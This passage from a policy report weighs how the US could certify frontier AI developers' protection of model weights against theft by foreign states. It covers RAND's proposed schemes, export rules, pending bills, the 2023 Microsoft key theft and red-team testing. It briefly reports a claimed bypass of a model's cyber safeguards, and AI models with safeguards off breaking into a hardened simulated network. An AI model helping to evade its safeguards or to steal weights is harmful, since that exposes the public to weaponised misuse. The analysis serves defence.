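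### RAND's industry-run plan

The Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO) would do much of the same work without a law. Developers and security experts would write the standards, accredit the auditors and decide who passed. A neutral panel would settle disputes, and government officials would attend without a vote. A developer would register a model, assess itself, go through an outside audit and appear in a public registry.

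Joining FASSO would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its decisions. A member that failed to fix a problem could lose its certificate, and FASSO could publish the failure.

The best argument for FASSO is that the people who run AI clusters may know which controls are worth the burden, since the most burdensome are not always the most effective. Mitch and colleagues also think that companies are more likely to take rules seriously if they helped write them. Under government rules, companies may do only the minimum needed to pass.

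But FASSO would have trouble keeping members if it were strict. Its main penalty would be publishing failures, and that prospect could stop developers from joining. Mitch and colleagues looked at two industry-run schemes, for the electric grid and for payment cards, and concluded that even these depend on powers the government has authorized. Nobody has given such powers to an AI consortium.

Customers might not press Marlow to secure its weights either. A bank that buys Marlow's model wants proof that Marlow protects the bank's records. If a foreign state copies the weights from the Texas cluster, the records are still safe and the model works as before. The bank's requirements, like FedRAMP's, therefore don't cover weight theft, and Marlow can meet them without securing the cluster.

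### How RAND compares the approaches

RAND also describes a fourth approach, in which developers regulate themselves and the government helps with standards, threat intelligence, penetration tests and staff vetting. The table below shows RAND's ratings of all four. RAND scores how well each approach limits the burden on industry, so the last column reverses that scale to show the burden itself.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
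|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | High |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

RAND's grades are judgments based on case studies and interviews, so their exact values deserve little weight. They are also not quite consistent, since a more detailed comparison in the same report rates FASSO's burden as moderate.

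SAFE-AI's security is rated "high" because the program is mandatory for every developer of the largest models and backed by penalties. Its performance standards aim at SL3 and SL4, below the SL5 required for the top tier of SecureAI, which is voluntary. But a thief looking for the weakest developer would face a bigger obstacle if all developers were at SL4 than if one were at SL5 and another at SL2.

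RAND says the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous people expect frontier AI to become and whether they trust the market to provide enough security, and it does not recommend an option itself. Someone who expects catastrophic harm from stolen models would want a law, while someone who expects less harm could reasonably prefer FASSO.

### What is a federal contract worth to a developer?

Contract conditions are quicker to introduce than a new law because the government already has purchasing rules to amend. But a developer can refuse to sell to the government, and will do so when the extra security costs more than the business is worth.

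The Pentagon's business with frontier AI developers looks fairly small so far. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that the Pentagon signed contracts with four of them in 2025, worth up to $200 million each. According to the unsigned paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the department actually spent nearly $200 million in total that year on bringing commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work.

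If Marlow received all of that money, it would make up 2 percent of the company's hypothetical $10 billion revenue. If four companies split it equally, Marlow's share would be half a percent of its revenue. Marlow would lose only the profit from giving up those sales, and a short delay to its commercial models would cost more than that.

Federal business has other attractions. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Vincent. That work brings influence and may lead to much larger contracts. The big cloud companies also have far more government business to lose than a company that only makes models. A strict condition would therefore work better on the clouds that serve the weights than on a separate developer's training cluster.

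Anthropic is one developer that gave up Pentagon business. The two disagreed in early 2026 over restrictions on military uses of Anthropic's models, and the department left the company out of the May agreements. Anthropic kept its restrictions and went on releasing frontier models. The comparison is imperfect because the dispute was about principle, not the cost of security, but it suggests that losing the Pentagon as a customer is not enough to make a leading developer accept terms it strongly dislikes.

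The threat to stop buying is also hard to believe. If two of the roughly five frontier developers failed a strict security test, the Pentagon would be under great pressure to grant a waiver. Mitch and colleagues report that security rules drive small companies out of defense work, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees. Frontier developers have enough money to comply, but they could also refuse and absorb the lost revenue.

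### The diffusion rule

The government has written detailed security terms for model weights once, through export permissions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports for the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, on January 13, 2025. The bureau worried that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks.

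The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also put model weights under export control for the first time. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), it covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It left out models with public weights and any closed model weaker than the best public one. Companies needed a license to export covered weights, which BIS would normally refuse. Exports to users in 18 allied countries and territories were largely exempt.

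A company based in the United States or one of those places could also store weights in most other countries, but only in a data center that met special security terms. BIS (2025) required the following, among other things:

- **Controls.** The data center had to meet NIST SP 800-53 in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High", plus nine further controls from the catalogue.
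- **Grading.** The operator had to treat the weights, and secret methods for advanced training, as high-impact information for confidentiality, integrity and availability.
- **Assessment.** An outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year. The assessor needed FedRAMP's recognition and experience of certifying a cloud at FedRAMP High.
- **Storage.** The weights had to sit on devices that no other organization used.
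- **Staff.** The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of China or other arms-embargoed countries.

The second item addresses the gap that leaves training clusters outside FedRAMP. BIS declared weights to be a kind of information that warrants the highest grade, so existing controls and assessors could be used for most of the certification. A future law or contract rule could copy BIS's sentence almost word for word.

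The rule also limited how fast data could leave. The operator had to decide how much output each connection to the weights needed for its job and block anything above that. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the connection had to be a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that only takes prompts and returns answers. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months takes about half a megabit per second. A busy public service would easily exceed that rate, so it would need the narrow interface.

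This is looser than the SL5 standard, which calls for a hardware cap on everything that leaves a weight enclave. It also lacks the four independent layers of security in RAND's benchmark for SL4. But it is clearly stricter than FedRAMP High alone, and existing firms could have assessed most of it.

The main weakness was that these terms imposed no duty on a developer that kept its weights in the United States and did not seek special status to build data centers abroad. Marlow, for example, could have trained and stored its best model in Texas without adding any security.

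Nobody had to comply with the rule. Most of it was due to take effect on May 15, 2025, and the security terms in January 2026. Chip and AI companies had objected that the rule would hold back development, and European officials feared losing access to chips. On May 13, BIS began to rescind it, told its staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement. So there is no evidence on what the security terms would have cost or whether data centers could have met them.

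### The June 2026 export letter

A year later, the Commerce Department used export law against a single developer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter Anthropic received on June 12, 2026. By Anthropic's account, the letter ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

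David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

The letter dealt with access to the models, not how Anthropic stored them. But it showed how quickly the government can act, since such a letter needs no public rulemaking. In principle, the department could require a license for a developer's weights and make good security a condition of it.

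Export control would be a clumsy tool. Rozenshtein notes that weights are the clearest thing for export law to cover. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive them. Inside the United States, a control on weights would mainly affect staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Marlow could lose some of its 15 foreign engineers in Texas, perhaps including the ones it needs to improve security. A letter to one company also gives other companies no standard to follow.

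### Federal and state law in December 2026

Many of the AI rules discussed in Washington in 2026 concern testing models before release. The result of such a test doesn't show whether the developer's cluster is well guarded, so the table separates testing rules from security rules.

| Measure | Status | On securing weights | On testing or releasing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO 14409 | In force | No duty on developers | Voluntary review |
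| Section 1513 | Law, but no public draft of the requirements | Requirements for Pentagon contractors | Not its main subject |
| Pentagon oversight bill | Proposed, October | Reports on access, incidents and theft | Reports on worrying model behavior |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June | A published framework that outsiders verify | Disclosure of catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, July | Theft of weights counts as a critical incident | Audits and transparency reports |
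| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported in September | None reported | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Mostly through developers' own frameworks | Transparency and incident reports |

EO 14409, the June order behind the government's voluntary review of frontier models, makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". It requires cybersecurity and insider-risk protections when a developer gives the government access to a model, but sets none for the developer's own copies.

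The review may be less voluntary than it looks. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the letter to Anthropic served as a warning to everyone else. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although no mandatory license existed. It released the model broadly only after the administration agreed in July. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory license without authority from Congress.

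A voluntary security certification program could work the same way. If the White House asked developers to meet SL3, and they believed refusing would bring trouble elsewhere, most would probably agree. But this pressure depends on who is president and how well each company gets on with the administration.

### The bills on weight security

The Senate bill on Pentagon oversight comes from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. According to Vincent, it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report who can access their weights and describe their security measures. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours and a serious vulnerability within seven days, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

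The bill would give the Pentagon much more information about developers' security. It would not require any particular level of protection, since its security guidance is voluntary. Its $100 million threshold would also give developers a reason to keep their contracts below that amount.

The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, goes further. Roll Call reports that large frontier developers would need a framework covering, among other things, the security of unpublished weights. Private verifiers, licensed through CAISI, would check twice a year whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Verifiers could not have ties to the companies they check, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

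This is close to certification. However, under the draft, each developer would write its own standard, and the verifier would judge whether it is good enough. One verifier might accept SL2 for a model that another would want at SL4. A common benchmark, such as RAND's or NIST's, would solve much of this problem. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examine how developers protect their weights. This would give lawmakers facts before they chose a security level.

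The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or altering or stealing them, as a "critical safety incident". A theft would qualify even if it had not yet caused harm, which is sensible because the harm may come months later.

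*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another draft that puts a duty of care on AI companies. Such a duty might cover careless security, but a court would have to decide what counts as careless. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, would also impose mandatory requirements. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse.

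AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes existing laws in California, New York and Illinois that concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined also require security measures, such as protecting weights against unauthorized access. But unlike certification, a general duty to protect weights leaves open which attackers the developer must stop and who checks compliance.

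Congress could also weaken these duties. Both the House and Senate drafts would override state laws, the House draft for three years. If Congress passed either with vague language on security, developers might have fewer obligations to protect their weights than they do now.

### What developers, the administration and advocates want

Most of the public argument has been about releases. OpenAI said it did not believe the government's access process "should become the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by RANE, a risk intelligence company. RANE warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help Chinese ones.

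Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have more power over releases. Days before the June letter, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and the letter made that request seem reasonable.

The administration says it opposes mandatory rules. In EO 14409, it promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and rules out using the order's review as a basis for licensing. But it was much less hands-off with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to set the terms, including disclosure and a right to go to court.

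AEI, a conservative think tank, prefers transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is strong for dangerous capabilities, which nobody can list in advance, but weaker for security, where measures such as vetting staff and requiring two people to approve access have been standard for decades. Transparency also works less well for security because a developer can't publish the details of its defenses without helping thieves.

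Objections to licensing are also somewhat weaker here, because a security inspector does not have to decide which answers a model may give or whether the public may use it. The standard can be public and the same for every company. An administration could still send harsh inspectors to a developer it disliked, and after 2026 that worry is plausible. Published standards, written findings and a right of appeal to a court would reduce the risk.

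### Can incentives do the job without a mandate?

The government could encourage developers to seek certification by offering those that earn a certificate help with staff vetting, threat warnings and red-team tests. Developers may value this help more than contracts.

But refusing this help to uncertified developers would be self-defeating, because thieves are most likely to target them. A better version would warn every frontier developer about attacks and reserve more expensive help, such as regular red-team tests, for those that accepted an outside assessment.

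Incentives also don't bind a developer that still refuses. If four of five developers reach SL4 and the fifth stays at SL2, a foreign service can steal a frontier model from the fifth. The other four have paid for protection while the country remains exposed, and each has less reason to keep paying. A law removes that problem by imposing the same cost on all five.

The case for a law is therefore strong, at least for the few companies at the frontier. The law wouldn't need SAFE-AI's lower tiers. Congress could limit it to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models distilled from them, which would exempt universities, start-ups and developers of models with public weights. Some companies would keep a training run just below the threshold, but this would happen with any threshold, and the regulator could lower it.

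The best objection to a legal duty is that it is too early to require SL4 or SL5, because neither has a finished standard and there are too few assessors to test for them. A law that required SL5 now would either stop frontier training or lead to many waivers. Congress could begin with duties that developers can already meet, such as reporting thefts within 72 hours and letting an outside firm test for SL3. It could then raise the required level on fixed dates as standards appear.

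These rules often don't last, and fixed dates would help with that problem too. The diffusion rule lasted four months and EO 14141 about six, and the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments before their main phase began. A developer that started a shielded building to satisfy any of them would have been building for a requirement that was then withdrawn or suspended. A statute is harder to withdraw, though section 1513 shows that an agency can take as long as it likes when it has no deadline.

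## Would accreditation stop a state from stealing the weights?

Even a lasting law would achieve little if a foreign state could still steal weights from certified developers. No federal program yet certifies how well a developer protects its weights, so most of the evidence on whether certification would prevent theft comes from other industries and from tests on simulated networks.

### The theft of officials' email in 2023

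In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's cloud email service, Exchange Online, and read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China and hundreds of other people. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The review was written by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

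When someone signs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is. Microsoft signs the token with a secret cryptographic key, and the mail service checks the signature. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could make its own tokens and sign in as other people without their passwords.

The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no alarm for old keys that were still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens let it open organizations' accounts too.

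The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, keeps a record of many of the tokens it issues, so it can reject tokens it did not issue. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the group had obtained it.

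It is unclear which accreditation covered the officials' mailboxes. The State Department had bought a Microsoft license for government agencies. Practical 365's *Penetration of Corporate User Account Led to Data Loss and Exploitation* guesses that, because the mailboxes were sensitive, they were in GCC High, Microsoft's cloud for sensitive government work, or its Defense Department equivalent. Wakeman (2024), a security architect at Microsoft, wrote that GCC High had completed several audits at FedRAMP High by April 2024.

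A higher grade might not have helped. The Board found that the government's compliance rules did not consistently require good practice in managing keys or issuing tokens, so an assessor could have approved every required control without asking how old the key was. The key also belonged to a consumer system, and because nobody at Microsoft knew it could open government mail, there was no obvious reason to include it in a government service's authorization boundary. A developer's training copy creates a similar risk, because a thief can reach the weights through a part of the company that the certificate does not cover.

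Certificates can also rest on incomplete evidence. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP authorized GCC High despite doubts about whether anyone could verify its security, and attached a kind of "buyer beware" notice for agencies. Microsoft describes a multi-year review by the Justice Department, accredited assessors and FedRAMP's own staff. According to Wakeman, Homeland Security, Justice and the FBI were among the agencies already using the service in April 2024. It is difficult to refuse a certificate to a product that agencies depend on, and the same would be true of a popular frontier model.

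How the theft was discovered is also worrying for AI developers. The State Department noticed it, not Microsoft. The department's security staff had written a custom alert called "Big Yellow Taxi", using detailed access logs that Microsoft sold as a premium feature. If a thief copies weights from a training cluster, no customer has logs that would show it, so the developer has to notice the theft on its own.

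Microsoft no longer had the logs it needed to trace the key. The Board recommends that cloud companies keep records of access to such keys while a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. Developers need a similar rule for weights. Copying a terabyte through a one-megabit-per-second cap takes about three months, so a developer that kept logs for only 30 days could lose the record of how the theft began.

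A limit on outbound data would not have stopped this theft, because a signing key is only a few kilobytes. Developers also use keys to control access to the weights, so an assessor who tested the limit but not the keys would repeat the mistake of 2023.

### What older security regimes show

RAND's study of compliance regimes in other industries gives some reason to think certification changes what companies do. Mitch and colleagues found that successful regimes had capable overseers with legal authority, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for failure. Regimes weak in any of these had more security gaps.

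The evidence for independent checks is especially clear. Under HIPAA, the federal law that protects health records, the government at first relied mainly on organizations to assess themselves. When it later audited a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards. Similarly, auditors found in 2019 that some Pentagon contractors that had vouched for their own security did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Partly because of that finding, the Pentagon decided to require the outside assessments that it suspended in July 2026.

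Audits only work if the overseer has enough staff. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. At one point, 60 investigators were responsible for more than a million organizations. A regulator for about five frontier developers would have a far easier job, although each inspection would be much harder.

Legal authority also mattered. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. The industry's own standards body asked for stronger powers, and in 2005 Congress gave it the authority to penalize violators.

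All of this evidence is about compliance, which is not the same as security. In the payment card industry, researchers found that some approved scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities. Companies therefore received certificates while serious weaknesses remained in their systems. Standards can also go out of date. A government review found that Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

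Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regimes produced the best security, because too little information about companies' actual security is public. Their cases suggest that a developer is more likely to follow a standard if someone independent checks, but they do not show that following the standard would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### Checklists and attack tests

The main objection to control lists is that they measure whether a company follows its policies, not whether an attacker could get in. An assessor might confirm that Marlow requires two people to approve any copying of the weights, while an attacker would look for the engineer who approves every request without reading it. A cybersecurity expert told RAND that organizations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they have finished.

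Lists are still useful. A security manager told RAND that the precise rules for handling classified information were easier to understand and follow than vaguer ones. Lists can also catch basic gaps like those auditors found at hospitals and defense contractors. Even the Microsoft breach partly supports using lists, because a rule requiring automatic key replacement would probably have made the stolen key useless. The Board accordingly recommended additions to NIST SP 800-53. But lists are mostly based on past attacks, and a well-funded state can look for a method they don't yet cover.

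An outcome standard sets a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Chemical plants had to meet 18 such standards, including ones for deterring theft and controlling access. For Marlow, the standard might be that no outsider can copy a usable version of the weights within a year. A red team could test this by trying to steal a dummy file of the same size.

The difficulty is giving the testers realistic time and money. The SL5 standard assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts and several years. Ten testers working for eight months would put in less than seven person-years, while 1,000 experts working for two years would put in 2,000, or about 300 times as much. Marlow has clearly failed if the testers steal the dummy file, but it may still be far from SL5 if they do not.

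Testers can make up some of the difference by starting with some of what an attacker would need. Marlow could give them an engineer's password, a door badge and an unpublished flaw in its software, on the assumption that a state would eventually obtain all three. The test would then show whether the remaining defenses hold.

RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for four independent layers of security. If each layer stopped 90 percent of attacks and the layers were truly independent, only one attack in 10,000 would get through all four. But if one administrator's account could switch off every layer, an attacker who took over that account would face almost no resistance. A checklist might count four layers in both cases, but testers who started with the administrator's password would find out whether that account could switch them all off.

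With outcome standards, however, assessors may disagree about how much security is enough, and reviewing each company's separate plan takes a lot of work. Mitch and colleagues found that many regimes combine the two approaches. A combination would also suit AI developers. All of them would have to meet a control list, and SL4 and SL5 would also require attack tests.

### How well do developers guard their weights now?

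There is little public evidence about how secure developers are now, and some of it is guesswork. In 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protections after it could not rule out that its newest model might help someone develop biological weapons. Google strengthened its security after finding that a Gemini model was close to being able to help with damaging cyberattacks. These are the companies' own accounts of what they did, and they don't show how well the measures work. Mitch and colleagues also cite former employees of frontier developers who described a lax attitude to security, but these accounts date from 2024 or earlier and may be outdated.

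The most credible statement is Anthropic's admission in August 2026 that its safeguards were not designed to stop state attackers who use previously unknown methods. A company has little reason to understate its own security. Anthropic's claims about other developers are only informed guesses, because it cannot see inside their networks.

The *Financial Times* figure, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, is an outside estimate. Anthropic disputes it, and the real levels could be higher or lower. Still, there is no public evidence that any frontier developer has reached SL4.

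### AI models that break into networks

Attackers are improving quickly. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network it had built.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended security practices, and unlike in its earlier networks, the institute did not deliberately leave a way in for the models to find.

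| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help and built or repaired their own tools when needed.

The conditions favored the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Breaking into a network is also easier than getting a terabyte of data out of it unnoticed.

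Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 17 percent of the Hard ones. A well-guarded training cluster with an alert security team might be closer in difficulty to the Elite challenges than to Zero Energy.

But models are improving too quickly for these limits to be a good basis for planning. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt against a hardened network.

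A foreign state may need access to an American company's best model only briefly, because models with public weights could soon catch up. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that these models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on The Last Ones, a cybersecurity test. The AI Security Institute cautions that this gap does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. A state could also steal a closed model, remove its safeguards, and use it to make later thefts easier.

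### Levels defined by people and money

RAND's security levels depend on how many people an attacker has, how long they work and how much they can spend. Its 2024 report gave rough figures for each category. The last column below shows how many runs each budget would buy at the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Runs at $168 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (SL1) | One person, several days | $1,000 | 6 |
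| Opportunistic professional (SL2) | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | 60 |
| Criminal syndicate or insider (SL3) | 10 people, several months | $1 million | 6,000 |
| Ordinary state operation (SL4) | 100 people, one year | $10 million | 60,000 |
| Top-priority state operation (SL5) | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 6 million |

The comparison exaggerates what an attacker could do with the money. The attacker also has to get hold of a model without safeguards, find an initial way in and hide its tracks. A state can also recruit spies or tamper with chips, which a criminal gang would find much harder. But skilled labor used to be one of the main differences between an amateur and an intelligence service, and it is becoming cheap. A cluster that could keep out criminals in January 2026 might, unchanged, not have kept them out in December.

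The levels can still be useful if they describe the attackers a developer should stop, since the measures needed to stop them can change. A certificate should therefore state its date and the strongest attack tools the testers used. It should also expire much sooner than the two years RAND suggests for SecureAI.

The British institute measures the length of a hacking task by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of task models can reliably complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a two-year certificate, the tasks would become 8 times longer at the slower rate and about 34 times longer at the faster one. Either trend could stop, but a defense tested today may not still hold when the certificate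 expires.

Cheap attacks also make small weaknesses more dangerous. Suppose Marlow spends $16,800 to run 100 independent AI attacks on its own cluster, at $168 each, and all of them fail. Marlow can then be 95 percent confident that each attack has less than a 3 percent chance of success. But an attacker with a 3 percent chance per attempt who tries 100 times has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Marlow would be safe only if its security team noticed the failed attempts and stopped the rest. Zero Energy had no defenders, so it did not test how well that would work.

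Frontier developers do have one advantage over most other targets, because they get the best models first. OpenAI could use a new model, with its safeguards off, to attack its own cluster months before a rival had anything as good. A certification program could require this test before each major release, and it would cost very little compared with training the model.

Developers can also rely more on defenses that don't require outwitting the attacker. A hardware cap on outbound data slows even the most skilled intruder, unless they find a flaw in the hardware or a way around the cap. The case for such a cap is therefore stronger now than when RAND wrote its benchmarks, and an assessor should give the cap more weight than a long list of software settings.

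### What the protection would cost

The largest drawback may be slower research, but no good public figure exists for it. Anthropic has tested how much isolated networks reduce productivity but does not appear to have published the result. As a rough calculation, suppose Marlow is six months ahead of a foreign rival and strict security slows its research by 10 percent. Marlow would lose a little over a month of progress a year, while a theft would wipe out its lead. Judged by the lead alone, the security is worth having if it reduces the yearly chance of a theft by more than 20 percentage points.

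That threshold is hard to meet if a theft was unlikely anyway, but easy to meet if a foreign state is already trying to steal the weights. The calculation leaves out the harm someone could do with the stolen model, which would justify more security. It also leaves out Marlow's American rivals, which might not slow down.

Developers also have to commit to construction years before they know how serious the threat will be, which is why the SL5 standard concentrates on shielded buildings and special chips. Nevo estimates that full-scale government sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The standard's near-ban on training across sites would add a further cost.

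Smaller companies keep paying after the first assessment. Mitch and colleagues mention system upgrades, new security plans, repeated assessments and staff training. The government offers small defense contractors free advice and training, which helps with the paperwork but does not pay for new equipment. Strict rules could therefore protect the largest AI developers from competition.

Slow certification can make security worse. FedRAMP took so long to authorize some cloud services that agencies used uncertified ones instead. If an AI program had the same backlog, agencies might use models from developers nobody had assessed.

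Requiring SL4 and SL5 only of the few companies at the frontier would spare most small developers the cost. But a start-up whose next model crossed the threshold would face all of it at once, just when it needed its money for training. It could rent space in a certified data center instead of building one, if one existed and accepted outside tenants. A program could also give new entrants a fixed period to move up from SL3, although their weights would be easier to steal in the meantime.
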